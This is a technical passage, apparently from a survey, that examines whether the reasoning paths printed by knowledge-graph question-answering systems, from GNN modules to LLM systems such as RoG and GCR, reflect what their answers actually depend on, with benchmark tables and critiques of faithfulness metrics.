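Usability is about 0.1 throughout, and on CommonsenseQA the nonsensical graph scores slightly higher than the original. These scores are low for explanations of correct answers, partly because the raters also saw the paths for the wrong choices. Those make up four-fifths of the paths for a CommonsenseQA question, and a wrong choice may have no relevant path. If every useful path belonged to a right choice, the average for right choices on the original graph would be about 0.4 on both data sets (0.081 × 5 and 0.111 × 4). Even under this most generous assumption, most of the paths to right answers would not be very useful.

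The ratings are unreliable. The raters' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.19, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so differences of 0.03 between two graphs are not meaningful. The printed example of a path from "print" to "handwritten" in the original graph also has a usability rating of 2.0, which the stated scale does not allow. This may be a misprint, or the raters may have used a longer scale that was later converted. The study also measured only plausibility, so it could not have shown whether the answers depended on the paths.

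### Replacing the graph network with a counter

If the graph does help on CommonsenseQA but the meaning of its paths matters so little, it is unclear what the graph modules do with it. To find out, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GNN is a Counter?*, analyzed MHGRN, QA-GNN and KagNet, an earlier system that encodes paths one by one.

They used a pruning method called sparse variational dropout, which treats each weight as a noisy quantity and adds a term to the training loss that rewards noise. Training keeps the noise low in weights that matter for answering, because noise there causes errors. In other weights, the noise grows until the method sets them to zero. The share of weights that survive in a layer indicates how much that layer matters for answering.

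In all three systems, pruning removed almost all the weights in the layers that read the initial concept embeddings, the only part of the graph input that distinguishes "desk" from "river". In QA-GNN, the relevance ratings were also dispensable. The layer that encodes each edge's relation and the types of the concepts at its ends kept many more of its weights. Accuracy did not fall, and for MHGRN it rose from 71.11 to 72.66 on CommonsenseQA. Because pruning happens during training, this shows that the networks can learn to do without concept embeddings, but the original, unpruned networks may still have used them.

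Wang and colleagues then built a module from only the parts that had survived. Their Graph Soft Counter gives every edge a number between 0 and 1, which a tiny network computes from the edge's relation and the types of its two concepts. As in QA-GNN, an extra node represents the question and answer choice and connects to the concepts they name. In each of two rounds, every edge adds the number from the node at one end to its own, and every node adds up the numbers on its edges. The extra node's final total is the graph's score, which the system adds to a score from RoBERTa.

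When the graph contains only concepts named in the question and choice, these two rounds are equivalent to adding up the numbers on all the edges, plus a fixed amount for each concept. In an invented example, the question is "Which fruit is yellow?" and the choices are "banana" and "cherry". The graph links "fruit" to "yellow" by "has property", links both choices to "fruit" by "is", and links only "banana" to "yellow" by "has property". The edge values below come from Wang and colleagues' list of the 30 highest numbers that their counter learned. The RoBERTa scores are made up, and the table leaves out the fixed amounts and all numbers too small for the list.

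| | Banana | Cherry |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit has property yellow (both directions) | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Choice is fruit | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Choice has property yellow | 0.24 | none |
| Graph score | 1.64 | 1.40 |
| RoBERTa score | 2.00 | 2.10 |
| Total | 3.64 | 3.50 |

RoBERTa scores "cherry" slightly higher, but the extra edge changes the answer to "banana". Without that edge, the totals would be 3.40 for "banana" and 3.50 for "cherry". The counter has no access to the words "banana" and "yellow", only to the fact that a concept from the choice has a concept from the question as a property. If the question were "Which fruit is not yellow?", the graph score would still favour "banana" by 0.24, and RoBERTa's scores would have to offset this for the system to answer correctly.

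Even so, the counter matches or beats the full networks. The next table gives the number of trainable parameters in each graph module and the accuracy of the whole system with RoBERTa.

| System | Graph parameters | CommonsenseQA (%) | OpenBookQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa alone | none | 68.69 | 64.80 |
| MHGRN | 547,000 | 71.11 | 66.85 |
| QA-GNN | 2,845,000 | 73.41 | 67.80 |
| Graph Soft Counter | 3,000 | 74.48 | 70.33 |

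The counter's lead over QA-GNN on CommonsenseQA is only about a point, and QA-GNN's own results vary by almost that much from run to run. On the official CommonsenseQA test, the counter scored 76.2 and QA-GNN 76.1. It is safer to say that the counter matches QA-GNN than that it beats it, but even that is remarkable for a module about a thousandth of the size. Wang and colleagues went further and simply tallied how often each combination of relation and concept types occurs, then passed the tallies to a small network, which scored 74.13.

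The counter was also most accurate when the graph included only the concepts named in the question and answer choice. Allowing up to 256 concepts lowered its accuracy to 73.89%. A graph limited to the named concepts can't contain a path through any other concept, such as the one from "child" through "classroom" to "schoolroom". The multi-hop paths that these systems print are therefore not needed to reach their level of accuracy on this data set.

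### Whether the counter explains itself

Wang and colleagues present the counter as highly interpretable because one can print the number on each edge and trace how it adds to the score. They take a higher number to mean a more important edge. But the nine highest numbers on their list all belong to edges between two question concepts, such as the edge from "fruit" to "yellow". The question's concepts are normally the same for every choice, so these edges add the same amount to every score. In the example above, the answer depends on the edge worth 0.24 and is unaffected by the edge worth 1.09. Because training compares choices with one another, it also does little to determine the numbers on edges between question concepts.

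The counter's arithmetic still explains its answers, since it is complete and anybody can redo it. But we have to compare the choices to find the edges that mattered. Printing the edge with the largest weight, which is roughly how MHGRN and QA-GNN produce their explanations, would give the wrong reason even for a system this simple.

### When a graph network does more than count

A counter could match QA-GNN on a test even if QA-GNN does not count. Wang and colleagues do find that the counter's correct answers overlap more with the graph networks' than with those of models without a graph. This is weak evidence that QA-GNN counts, because a more accurate model's correct answers will overlap more with any other model's. Even two training runs of the counter were both right on only 69% of the questions.

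Yasunaga and colleagues had already run a test that requires more than counting. They trained QA-GNN to answer logical queries over part of Freebase, such as a query for the presidents of European countries that have not held the World Cup. QA-GNN ranked the right answer in its top three 40% of the time, compared with 15% for a language model alone.

The counter's design makes it unsuitable for queries like this. Its edge numbers don't depend on the wording of the question, so it would treat a "president" edge the same whether the query was for a president or a capital. The numbers are also never negative, so an edge can only raise a score, but having held the World Cup should lower a country's. A graph network has neither limit, and the pilot suggests that it can make some use of this freedom. It is hard to say how much, because the language model in the comparison had no access to the graph.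 Some of the 25-point difference must come from having the facts. Separating this from the ability to reason over them would require a comparison with another system that has the facts, such as a counter or one of the soft walkers.

QA-GNN also did better than RoBERTa and MHGRN on CommonsenseQA questions that contain words such as "not" or "unlikely", scoring 58.8% against 54.2% and 54.8%. Its score fell to 55.1% when Yasunaga and colleagues cut the connections between its added node and the concepts. In a set of edited questions, it changed its answer correctly when they inserted or removed a "not", though it failed on a double negation. This is the best evidence that its text and graph work together on something that counting would not capture. Wang and colleagues do not report the counter's accuracy on negated questions, which is needed to test this.

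The counter shows that a system can reach the same accuracy on CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA without representing paths at all, so we can't tell from a system's accuracy whether it reasons along them.

### Training a model on which parts of the graph matter

The systems above learn where to direct attention only from whether the final answer is right. Aaron Chan and Xiang Ren, two of the researchers who had altered ConceptNet, then worked with other colleagues to try to teach the model which parts of the graph it should attend to.

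They made two kinds of label for the training questions. A coarse label records whether the graph as a whole was useful. They train one model with the graph and one without, and compare the probabilities $p_{\text{graph}}$ and $p_{\text{text}}$ that the two give to each choice:

$$s_c = \begin{cases} p_{\text{graph}} - p_{\text{text}} & \text{for the correct choice} \\ p_{\text{text}} - p_{\text{graph}} & \text{for a wrong choice} \end{cases}$$

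If the graph raises the probability of the correct choice from 0.40 to 0.65, then $s_c$ is 0.25 and the graph is labeled "useful". A fine label rates the usefulness of a single concept or path. In one version, Chan and colleagues remove each concept or path from the graph, measure how much the probability changes, and mark the 10% that help most. This method intervenes on one path at a time, which the experiment with altered graphs did not do.

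To see how much such labels could help at best, Chan and colleagues first gave the models the labels for the test questions. The score of MHGRN with RoBERTa on CommonsenseQA rose from 73.33% to as much as 98.63%. But making the labels requires the correct answer, and the sign in the formula flips for wrong choices, so the labels reveal much of the answer. Chan and colleagues treat these results only as upper bounds.

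In the real system, SalKG, the model has to predict the labels for new questions. The table gives accuracy with RoBERTa.

| Training | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | CommonsenseQA, relation network | OpenBookQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, relation network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 69.65 | 69.65 | 68.73 | 68.73 |
| Graph, no labels | 73.14 | 71.37 | 68.87 | 66.80 |
| Coarse labels | 73.64 | 73.11 | 69.93 | 71.29 |
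| Fine labels | 70.00 | 71.64 | 64.82 | 62.29 |
| Both | 73.37 | 74.13 | 70.20 | 70.47 |

Coarse labels raise scores in every case, by between 0.5 and 4.5 points. Fine labels on their own mostly lower them. For MHGRN on CommonsenseQA, training attention on randomly chosen concepts gave 73.09%, compared with 70.00% for concepts shown to matter by removing them. Chan and colleagues believe that fine labels push the model to concentrate on particular parts of the graph even when none of it is useful, so it learns patterns that don't generalise. Fine labels lower scores less when a coarse prediction first determines whether to use the graph, and with the relation network on CommonsenseQA this combination gives the best result of all.

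The OpenBookQA results also bear on the experiment with altered graphs. RoBERTa alone scores 68.73% here, and adding MHGRN without labels raises that by only 0.14 points. Wang and colleagues report 64.80% and 66.85% for the same two systems. The two scores for RoBERTa alone differ by almost four points, more than MHGRN adds in either paper. If ConceptNet contributes almost nothing on OpenBookQA, we should expect models to do just as well without it.

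The coarse prediction is the most promising part of SalKG for interpretability. SalKG blends the answers of a model that uses the graph and a model that uses only the text, and the coarse prediction sets the weight of each. If the graph model gets a weight of 0.1 on a question, any path printed with the answer should carry a warning that the answer came mostly from the text-only model. Neither OREOLM nor MHGRN provides a comparable weighting.

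However, the share does not measure faithfulness, because the labels mark a graph as useful only when it moves the model towards the correct answer. A graph that moves the model away from a correct answer to a wrong one is labelled "not useful", even though it decisively influences the outcome. Someone investigating a wrong answer would want to see that graph. The unsigned change in probability, an intermediate result of the same experiment, would help them more than the label.

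### How far this applies to newer models

All these results come from BERT and RoBERTa, which date from 2018 and 2019. Even in 2021, increasing a model's size could help more on CommonsenseQA than adding a graph. UnifiedQA, a language model with 11 billion parameters and no graph, scored 79.1% on the official test, ahead of both QA-GNN and the counter. The counter also outscored at least one later design, GreaseLM, by 79.1% to 78.5% on the CommonsenseQA development questions.

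Some of the findings depend on the architecture. MHGRN drops the middle concept because its formula has no term for it, and the counter works because its module receives types instead of names. A system that writes its paths into a prompt gives the language model every name and relation as words, so these two findings do not necessarily apply to it. Its language model can still answer without using the graph, though, and on more questions than before. BERT could answer about half of CommonsenseQA without help, while a current model can answer far more from its parametric knowledge.

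## Reasoning on Graphs and later systems that put paths in the prompt

OREOLM gives its language model an average of entity vectors, and MHGRN drops the middle concept of a path. A system can avoid both problems by writing each path into the prompt, with every entity and relation in words. Many systems built since 2023 work this way, and several of their papers have "faithful" in the title. These systems make it much harder for an invented fact to enter the path, but they mostly leave the step from the path to the answer unconstrained, and few experiments test that step.

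### From a plan to an answer

*Reasoning on Graphs* introduced RoG, which answers a question in three steps. One of its example questions is "What type of government is used in the country with Northern District?" A language model first proposes relation paths, which Luo and colleagues call plans. One plan for this question goes from an administrative division to the country it belongs to, and from there to a form of government. A search program then starts at Northern District and follows each plan through Freebase, where it finds this reasoning path:

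$$\text{Northern District} \xrightarrow{\text{division of}} \text{Israel} \xrightarrow{\text{form of government}} \text{parliamentary system}$$

Finally, the same language model receives the question and all the retrieved paths, then writes the answer, "Parliamentary system", and an explanation that goes through the two hops.

RoG uses its three most probable plans for each question. The plans contain no entities, so they still work after the facts change. For example, if Israel changed its form of government, only the triple recording it would need to change.

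This path is traceable and supports the answer, but RoG had some help because the data set already links the name in the question to the right entity in Freebase. ChatGPT, which Luo and colleagues use as a comparison, received only the text of the question and asked which country was meant. They present this reply as a lack of knowledge, although a person might well have asked the same thing.

### What counts as a good plan in training

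Like Hu and colleagues with OREOLM, Luo and colleagues start from a formula with a hidden path, here a relation path $z$:

$$P(a \mid q, G) = \sum_z P(a \mid q, z, G)\, P(z \mid q)$$

The second factor is the probability that the model proposes plan $z$ for question $q$. The first is the probability that it then gives answer $a$, using what the plan retrieves from the graph $G$. There are too many possible plans to add up, so training raises a lower bound on the logarithm of this sum:

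$$\log P(a \mid q, G) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\big[\log P(a \mid q, z, G)\big] - D_{\text{KL}}\big(Q(z)\,\|\,P(z \mid q)\big)$$

$Q$ is a distribution over the plans that training treats as good. The first term rewards the model for answering correctly when given paths from those plans. Training also reduces the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's own plans are from $Q$.

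To build $Q$, Luo and colleagues find the shortest paths in the graph from the entity in the question to the labelled answer. They give each of the resulting relation paths the same weight, which turns the second term into a simple loss:

$$L_{\text{plan}} = -\frac{1}{|Z^*|} \sum_{z \in Z^*} \log P(z \mid q)$$

$Z^*$ is the set of relation paths that these shortest paths follow. A plan therefore counts as good if it reaches the labelled answer in the fewest hops, regardless of what its relations mean.

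As with OREOLM's path loss, a relation that reaches the answer by coincidence earns as much credit as one that fits the question. If someone was born and died in the same city, "place of birth" is as good a plan as "place of death" for a question about where they died. This may explain why RoG's top three plans for a question about where Edgar Allan Poe died include his place of birth as well as his place of death. Poe was born in Boston and died in Baltimore, so the prompt can contain a path to the wrong city, which the model has to disregard.

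### Removing the paths or choosing them at random

Luo and colleagues tested reduced versions of RoG, and the results show more about the role of the paths than the examples do. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Version | WebQuestionsSP | ComplexWebQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Full RoG | 70.8 | 56.2 |
| No paths in the prompt | 49.7 | 33.8 |
| Random paths in the prompt | 35.2 | 37.6 |
| Every retrieved path's last entity given as an answer | 49.6 | 22.3 |
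| Majority vote among the retrieved paths | 48.0 | 26.5 |

On WebQuestionsSP, random paths lower the score by 14 points compared with no paths, so the model's answers do respond to what is in the prompt. Luo and colleagues write that random plans perform worse than no plans, but on ComplexWebQuestions random plans score about four points higher. Some random paths may happen to contain the answer, and a model trained with paths in its prompt may work badly without any.

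That second possibility makes the "no paths" row a poor measure of what the model knows. A fairer comparison uses the same base model, LLaMA2-Chat-7B from 2023, trained only on the questions and answers. Its first answer was correct on 73.9% of WebQuestionsSP, against 85.8% for RoG, and on 53.5% of ComplexWebQuestions, against 62.7%. By the calculation we used for OREOLM, the graph-free model missed at least 14% of the questions RoG answered correctly on the first data set and 15% on the second. The true shares could be higher, but these totals are also consistent with the graph-free model answering about 85% of those questions correctly.

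The last two rows of the table show results without the language model in the final step. The large drop shows how much of RoG's accuracy comes from the model's choice among the retrieved paths, and a path does not record why the model chose it. In another of Luo and colleagues' examples, RoG had to name the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series. It retrieved two paths with identical relations through the St. Louis Cardinals, one ending at Busch Stadium and the other at Roger Dean Stadium. RoG answered "Busch Stadium" and cited the first path as its reason, although the second supports Roger Dean Stadium equally well. Neither path includes the fact that the Cardinals use Roger Dean for spring training. The model may have used that fact from its weights, or it may have picked the path that came first.

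Luo and colleagues also trained RoG to explain its answers, using explanations that ChatGPT wrote after being given 2,000 training questions with their paths and correct answers. This teaches a model to make a given answer sound as if it follows from the paths. The paper's table of "faithful and interpretable reasoning" includes a question about Louisiana's time zone. RoG correctly answered "Central Time Zone", but explained that Alexandria contains Louisiana, that the United States contains Alexandria, and that the United States is in the Central Time Zone. The first and third claims are wrong, because Alexandria is a city in Louisiana and the United States has several time zones.

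### Allowing only paths that exist

RoG's planner can still propose relations that don't form a path in the graph. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that 33% of RoG's reasoning contained hallucination errors. The system it introduces, GCR, prevents such errors while the model is writing.

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before it starts, GCR collects every path of up to two hops from the entities in the question and turns each into a sequence of tokens. It stores these in a trie, a tree in which sequences with the same beginning share a branch. The model's probability for a path $w$ then becomes

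$$P(w \mid q) = \prod_i P(w_i \mid q, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\; C(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

where $w_i$ is the path's token number $i$. $C$ is 1 if the tokens so far are the beginning of some stored path, and 0 if they are not. Once the model has written "Paris → capital of →", for example, the trie might allow only "France". A model that strongly preferred "Germany" would still have to write "France".

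GCR constrains only the path, so the model, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, writes its proposed answer without restriction. GCR then gives ten paths and their proposed answers to a second model, ChatGPT or GPT-4o-mini, which writes the final answer. The answer that the user receives therefore comes two unconstrained steps after the guaranteed path.

Luo and colleagues measure the "faithful reasoning ratio", the share of correctly answered questions for which the system's path is in the graph. GCR scores 100% because it can only write paths that are in the graph. The ratio measures traceability and does not cover the paths behind wrong answers.

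When the same test was run without the constraint, the share of correct answers on ComplexWebQuestions with a traceable path fell to 48.1%, but the system found a correct answer almost as often as before. For about half of its correct answers, the model had written a path that is not in the graph. Luo and colleagues conclude that reasoning without the constraint cannot be trusted. But if forcing the paths to be real hardly changes accuracy, many of these answers may not depend on the real paths either. On WebQuestionsSP, accuracy fell significantly without the constraint, so the paths seem to matter more there.

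One of Luo and colleagues' examples shows the problem. The question asks where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from. Without the constraint, the model generated a path giving his place of birth as Tampa, then the correct answer, "Mobile, Alabama". That answer can't have come from the path, because the path contradicts it. With the constraint, GCR generated a path giving his place of birth as Mobile and answered "Mobile". Luo and colleagues present the second version as faithful, but the model had already produced this answer without a correct path. We could test whether the path now mattered by changing Russell's birthplace in the graph to Tampa and seeing whether the answer changed too.

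The constraint does not guarantee that a path supports its answer either. To find the wife of the historian Niall Ferguson, GCR followed a path from him to his son Thomas, and from Thomas to another parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. She is Ferguson's wife, but the same relations would have led to someone else if the path had gone through a child from an earlier marriage. Freebase may encourage such detours because it represents each marriage with an extra node, which makes the route from husband to wife as long as the route through a child. GCR is trained on shortest paths, so its training does not favor the marriage route when both are the same length.

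### When a second model writes the answer

Without the second model, GCR's precision (the share of its answers that are correct) falls from 80.0% to 58.0% on WebQuestionsSP and from 61.1% to 32.8% on ComplexWebQuestions. Its recall (the share of the correct answers that it finds) falls much less, from 76.9% to 70.1% and from 66.6% to 64.3%. So the second model mainly helps by rejecting wrong proposals, all of which come with real paths in the graph. A user who sees only the path to the accepted answer can't tell why the model rejected the others.

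Luo and colleagues also gave the same paths to different second models. F1 on WebQuestionsSP ranged from 67.6 with Qwen2-7B to 74.1 with GPT-4o-mini, so some of the answers must have depended on which model read the paths.

Many of the questions also don't require a graph. On WebQuestionsSP, ChatGPT alone reached 83.5% when it answered each question several times and kept the most consistent answer, while GCR with ChatGPT reached 92.6%. On ComplexWebQuestions, the figures were 56.0% and 72.7%. ChatGPT alone therefore missed at least 10% of the questions that GCR answered correctly on WebQuestionsSP, and at least 23% on ComplexWebQuestions. The gain was smaller when the second model was already strong. On CommonsenseQA, GCR raised ChatGPT from 79% to 85%, but GPT-4o-mini only from 91% to 94%.

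### Searching one hop at a time

*Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) makes the language model search the graph itself. At each hop, the system lists the relations that leave the current entities, and the model picks the most promising ones. The model then picks from the entities those relations lead to, usually keeping three paths. If it judges that the paths are enough to answer the question, it writes the answer from them. Otherwise, the search continues for another hop. On WebQuestionsSP, Luo and colleagues found that Think-on-Graph took an average of 11.6 calls to the language model and 16 seconds per question, compared with two calls and 3.6 seconds for GCR.

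Keeping only three paths can lose the answer early. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, give the example of a question about American directors who have worked with winners of the Oscar for Best Actor. The graph lists 97 winners, so the search drops 94 of them before it looks for any directors. The model may also rely on its memory to decide which directors are American. When the search fails altogether, Think-on-Graph lets the model answer from memory, so the system's answers can come from either source.

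*FiDeLiS* (Sui, He and colleagues, 2024) also searches hop by hop, but first narrows the candidates with a separate retrieval step. The language model scores each possible extension of a path, and the search stops once the model judges that the answer can be deduced from the path. This check is aimed at support, which RoG and GCR do not test, as well as traceability. Its weakness is that it relies on a language model's judgement. A model that has already learned that Busch Stadium is the Cardinals' home might accept the World Series path as sufficient, even though an identical path leads to Roger Dean.

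### Tagging each step with its source

A path would be easier to interpret if the system marked where it had relied on something other than the path. In *KG-TRACES*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to do this. The model learns to predict relation paths and full reasoning paths, and to tag each step of its written reasoning. One tag marks whether the step came from the graph or was inferred by the model, and another marks whether the step was needed for the answer. When a graph is available, the system retrieves paths much as RoG does. If there is no graph, the model generates paths from its weights and reasons from those.

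A larger model, Qwen-72B-Instruct, wrote the tagged reasoning used to train KG-TRACES. It was given each question, the correct answer and some paths that might be useful, and was told to explain the answer and tag its steps. Wu and colleagues describe the second kind of tag as showing a step's causal relevance, but the larger model assigned these tags by judging text it had just written. Wu and colleagues did not delete a step or a path to see whether the answer changed, which is how Chan and colleagues made their labels for SalKG.

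Wu and colleagues had three language models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate the quality of this training text. The average score was 8.1 out of 10 for WebQuestionsSP and 7.4 for ComplexWebQuestions. People then examined 150 examples and judged 86% and 83% of them, respectively, to be logically sound and factually correct. Both checks assess the reasoning as text, so they mainly concern traceability and support.

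A correct source tag can also be unfaithful, since a model can tag "France uses the euro" as a fact from the graph even if its answer came from what it learned in training.

### Classing answers by how the system produced them

Where possible, the system that Liu and colleagues published in August 2026 takes its final answer from a database query instead of from the language model. The model chooses a chain of relations that leads to candidate answers and, if necessary, a second chain that checks a condition. The system turns these chains into a query and returns the resulting entities as the answer. As with the older graph-only walkers, deleting a triple that the query needs removes the answer, regardless of what the language model has memorized.

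Two fallbacks handle failures. If the system finds candidates but can't check the condition in the graph, the model filters the candidates using its own knowledge. If it finds no usable chain at all, the model answers from memory. Liu and colleagues turn these three cases into a score, the Knowledge-Grounded Rate:

$$\text{KGR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w(a_i), \qquad w(a_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{answer produced by the graph} \\ 0.5 & \text{graph and memory combined} \\ 0 & \text{answer produced from memory} \end{cases}$$

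$N$ is the number of questions, and $a_i$ is the class of the answer to question $i$. A second score, Faithful-F1, multiplies this rate by the ordinary F1. The table gives both scores, as percentages, for Liu and colleagues' system, CCoR, and for two systems that search through entities, Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph. Plan-on-Graph makes a plan and revises it during the search.

| Language model | System | WebQuestionsSP: F1 | KGR | Faithful-F1 | ComplexWebQuestions: F1 | KGR | Faithful-F1 |
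|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | No graph, step-by-step prompt | 46.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Think-on-Graph | 57.5 | 56.5 | 32.5 | 41.2 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Plan-on-Graph | 64.0 | 63.3 | 40.5 | 42.2 | 37.1 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | CCoR | 78.0 | 90.4 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 69.1 | 39.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Think-on-Graph | 56.3 | 56.4 | 31.8 | 37.3 | 28.6 | 10.7 |
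| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Plan-on-Graph | 64.6 | 62.8 | 40.6 | 41.4 | 35.8 | 14.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | CCoR | 73.5 | 86.1 | 63.3 | 60.3 | 74.2 | 44.7 |

Rates are low on ComplexWebQuestions, where Think-on-Graph scores 30.3% with GPT-4.1-mini. The share of its answers that came from memory alone is therefore between nearly 40%, if every answer that used the graph was mixed, and about 70%, if all of those answers came fully from the graph. CCoR relied more on the graph with a newer model. On 500 ComplexWebQuestions items with explicit conditions, its rate rose from 61.9% with GPT-4.1-mini to 77.3% with GPT-5.4-mini, while F1 rose only from 62.3 to 65.1.

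The score records which stage of a system produced each answer, not what the answer depended on. For CCoR these are nearly the same, because the database returns the answers in the top class. The classes are harder to interpret for the other systems. Think-on-Graph could score 56.5% on WebQuestionsSP only if at least 13% of its answers were in the top class, yet a language model writes its answers after reading the paths. That model could have relied on its memory at the last step without leaving any trace. RoG and GCR, which Liu and colleagues did not score, would raise the same difficulty on nearly every question.

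Multiplying two averages also hides whether the grounded answers are the correct ones. Suppose a system answers 50 questions from the graph and 50 from memory, and gets 50 of the 100 right. Its Faithful-F1 is 25% whether the correct answers all came from the graph or all came from memory.

Liu and colleagues illustrate CCoR with a question about which of the athlete Nate Robinson's teams has the fight song "Bow Down to Washington". CCoR found eight teams, checked the song in the graph, and returned the labelled answer, the Washington Huskies football team. Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph answered "University of Washington" and got no credit. But Robinson also played basketball for the university, so CCoR's answer is incomplete even though its query shows exactly how the system reached it.

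### What wrong labels do to the scores

Labels like this one are common. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, inspected more than 1,000 questions from 16 data sets by hand. They judged only 52% of 100 sampled WebQuestionsSP items to be correct (with a margin of error of about ten percentage points), and 49.3% of 300 from ComplexWebQuestions (about six points). The rejected items include wrong answers and badly posed questions. For example, "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" has the label "2005", and a question about what George Wilson does for a living doesn't specify which one. Other labels list only some of the right answers, or are out of date. Exact matching adds more errors, such as rejecting "Australian dollar" when the label is "AUD".

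These faults affect the paths as well as the answers. RoG and GCR both learn from the shortest paths to the labelled answer. If the graph connects Andy Murray to 2005, the model learns to use this connection to answer a question about a place. The faithful reasoning ratio includes only answers that match the label, so it can count the path to 2005 as faithful and leave out a path to the town where Murray started.

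GCR scored 92.6% on WebQuestionsSP. If only 52% of the labels are correct, then GCR's answer matched a faulty label on about 40% of all questions. Where the label is merely incomplete, the matching answer can still be right. In other cases, GCR may have learned patterns in the data set's labels from its training questions, or used the same faulty Freebase fact that the label came from.

The last possibility would be evidence that the graph matters. One question in WebQuestionsSP is who is president of Peru "now", and the labeled answer is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. A recent language model's training data includes the names of his successors, so if the model answers "Humala" when given a Freebase path, the path probably changed its answer. The question is therefore a fairly good test of faithfulness, although the audit is right to reject it as a test of accuracy. The GRACE test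 deliberately creates such conflicts between the path and what the model learned in training.

Zhang and colleagues also built a cleaner data set from Wikidata, KGQAGen-10k. GPT-4.1 generated the questions from small pieces of the graph, and a database query had to confirm each answer. In a check of 300 items, 96.3% were correct. The table shows accuracy on the data set's 1,079 test questions. The scoring relies on GPT-4o-mini to match answers that mean the same thing but are worded differently. The last column repeats the calculation we used for RoG.

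| System | Language model alone (%) | With the graph (%) | Least share of correct answers that the model alone got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG with LLaMA2-7B | 12.3 | 27.3 | 55% |
| GCR with GPT-4o | 54.2 | 59.0 | 8% |
| Think-on-Graph with GPT-4o | 54.2 | 59.9 | 9% |
| Plan-on-Graph with GPT-4o | 54.2 | 60.2 | 10% |
| LLaMA2-7B given the right facts | 12.3 | 73.8 | 83% |
| GPT-4o given the right facts | 54.2 | 84.9 | 36% |

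The last two rows show what happens when the prompt contains exactly the facts behind the question. LLaMA2-7B goes from 12.3% to 73.8%, so most of its correct answers must have depended on those facts. The task is easier than real retrieval because such a small set of facts contains few entities that could be the answer, but the result still shows that language models can answer from facts in their prompts. The three systems built on GPT-4o add only five or six points to its score alone, which suggests that they often fail to find the right facts. Any one of their correct answers may have depended on the path, but these totals are consistent with GPT-4o being able to give about nine in ten of those answers without it.

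## Comparing the path a model states with what it knows and computes

*Reasoning on Graphs* and its successors give a language model a path from the graph. Researchers can also ask a model to answer and explain itself from its own knowledge, then check the explanation against the graph. *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compared models' written steps with facts in Freebase. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) compared the bridge entity that a model names with what the researchers could read from its internal states. Both studies found many right answers with wrong explanations. *NeuroFaith* also found right explanations that the researchers could not detect in the computation that produced the answer.

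### Turning written steps into triples

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning step by step before it answers. Nguyen and colleagues included five worked examples in the prompt so that the models would number their steps and put one fact in each. They then matched each step to a triple. A network called Sentence-BERT, which represents sentences as vectors, found the ten triples closest in meaning to the step, and each of these received a score:

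$$\tilde{\tau} = \frac{\tau + \epsilon_h + \epsilon_t}{3}$$

Here $\tau$ is the similarity in meaning, and $\epsilon_h$ and $\epsilon_t$ measure, from 0 to 1, how fully the names of the triple's first and second entities appear in the step. If the best triple scores below 0.7, the step counts as a factual error. If every step passes, the program checks that each triple starts where the previous one ended and that the chain reaches the correct answer.

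Nguyen and colleagues call reasoning "faithful" if it passes these checks, which require the reasoning to be traceable and the answer to be right. The checks do not test what the answer depended on.

One of their questions asks for the currency of the country where the Brazilian cruzado was also used. One model wrote that the cruzado was Brazil's currency from 1986 to 1989, then that the cruzado was used in Brazil, and answered "Brazilian real". The answer is right and both steps are true, but the two steps match the same triple, and neither mentions the real. The program correctly rejects this path because the second hop is missing.

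The program can also reject a true step. Asked where the author of "The Story of My Life" died, a model wrote that Helen Keller died in Connecticut. The closest triple gives her place of death as Easton, which is in Connecticut, but it scores only 0.57, so the program counts the step as an error. To keep the graph small, Nguyen and colleagues included only the facts that the data sets' own queries return, so the program would also reject a step that states a true fact from elsewhere in Freebase.

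### Recognising a good path and writing one

Before asking the models to write paths, Nguyen and colleagues showed them a question, its answer and a path, and asked whether the path was a valid way to reach the answer. Some paths were correct, while others had random entities swapped in, had their triples in the wrong order, or belonged to a different question. The table gives the percentage of paths each model judged correctly on ComplexWebQuestions, without worked examples in the prompt. The last row shows a hypothetical model that rejects every path.

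| Model | Valid path | Wrong entities | Wrong order | Other question's path | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 33B | 83.5 | 99.4 | 90.2 | 98.0 | 92.8 |
| ChatGPT | 70.3 | 99.7 | 93.4 | 96.1 | 89.9 |
| LLaMA2-Chat 70B | 18.8 | 99.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 | 78.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 94.9 | 94.7 | 61.4 | 48.0 | 74.8 |
| Always "no" | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75.0 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that all the models can recognize valid reasoning. The results support this for Vicuna and ChatGPT, but LLaMA2 scored 78% despite rejecting four-fifths of the valid paths. Worked examples lowered the scores of four of the six models. One of those examples labels the path from the Cardinals to Roger Dean Stadium as invalid. RoG had retrieved that path from Freebase, so agreeing with the label requires knowledge that the path does not contain.

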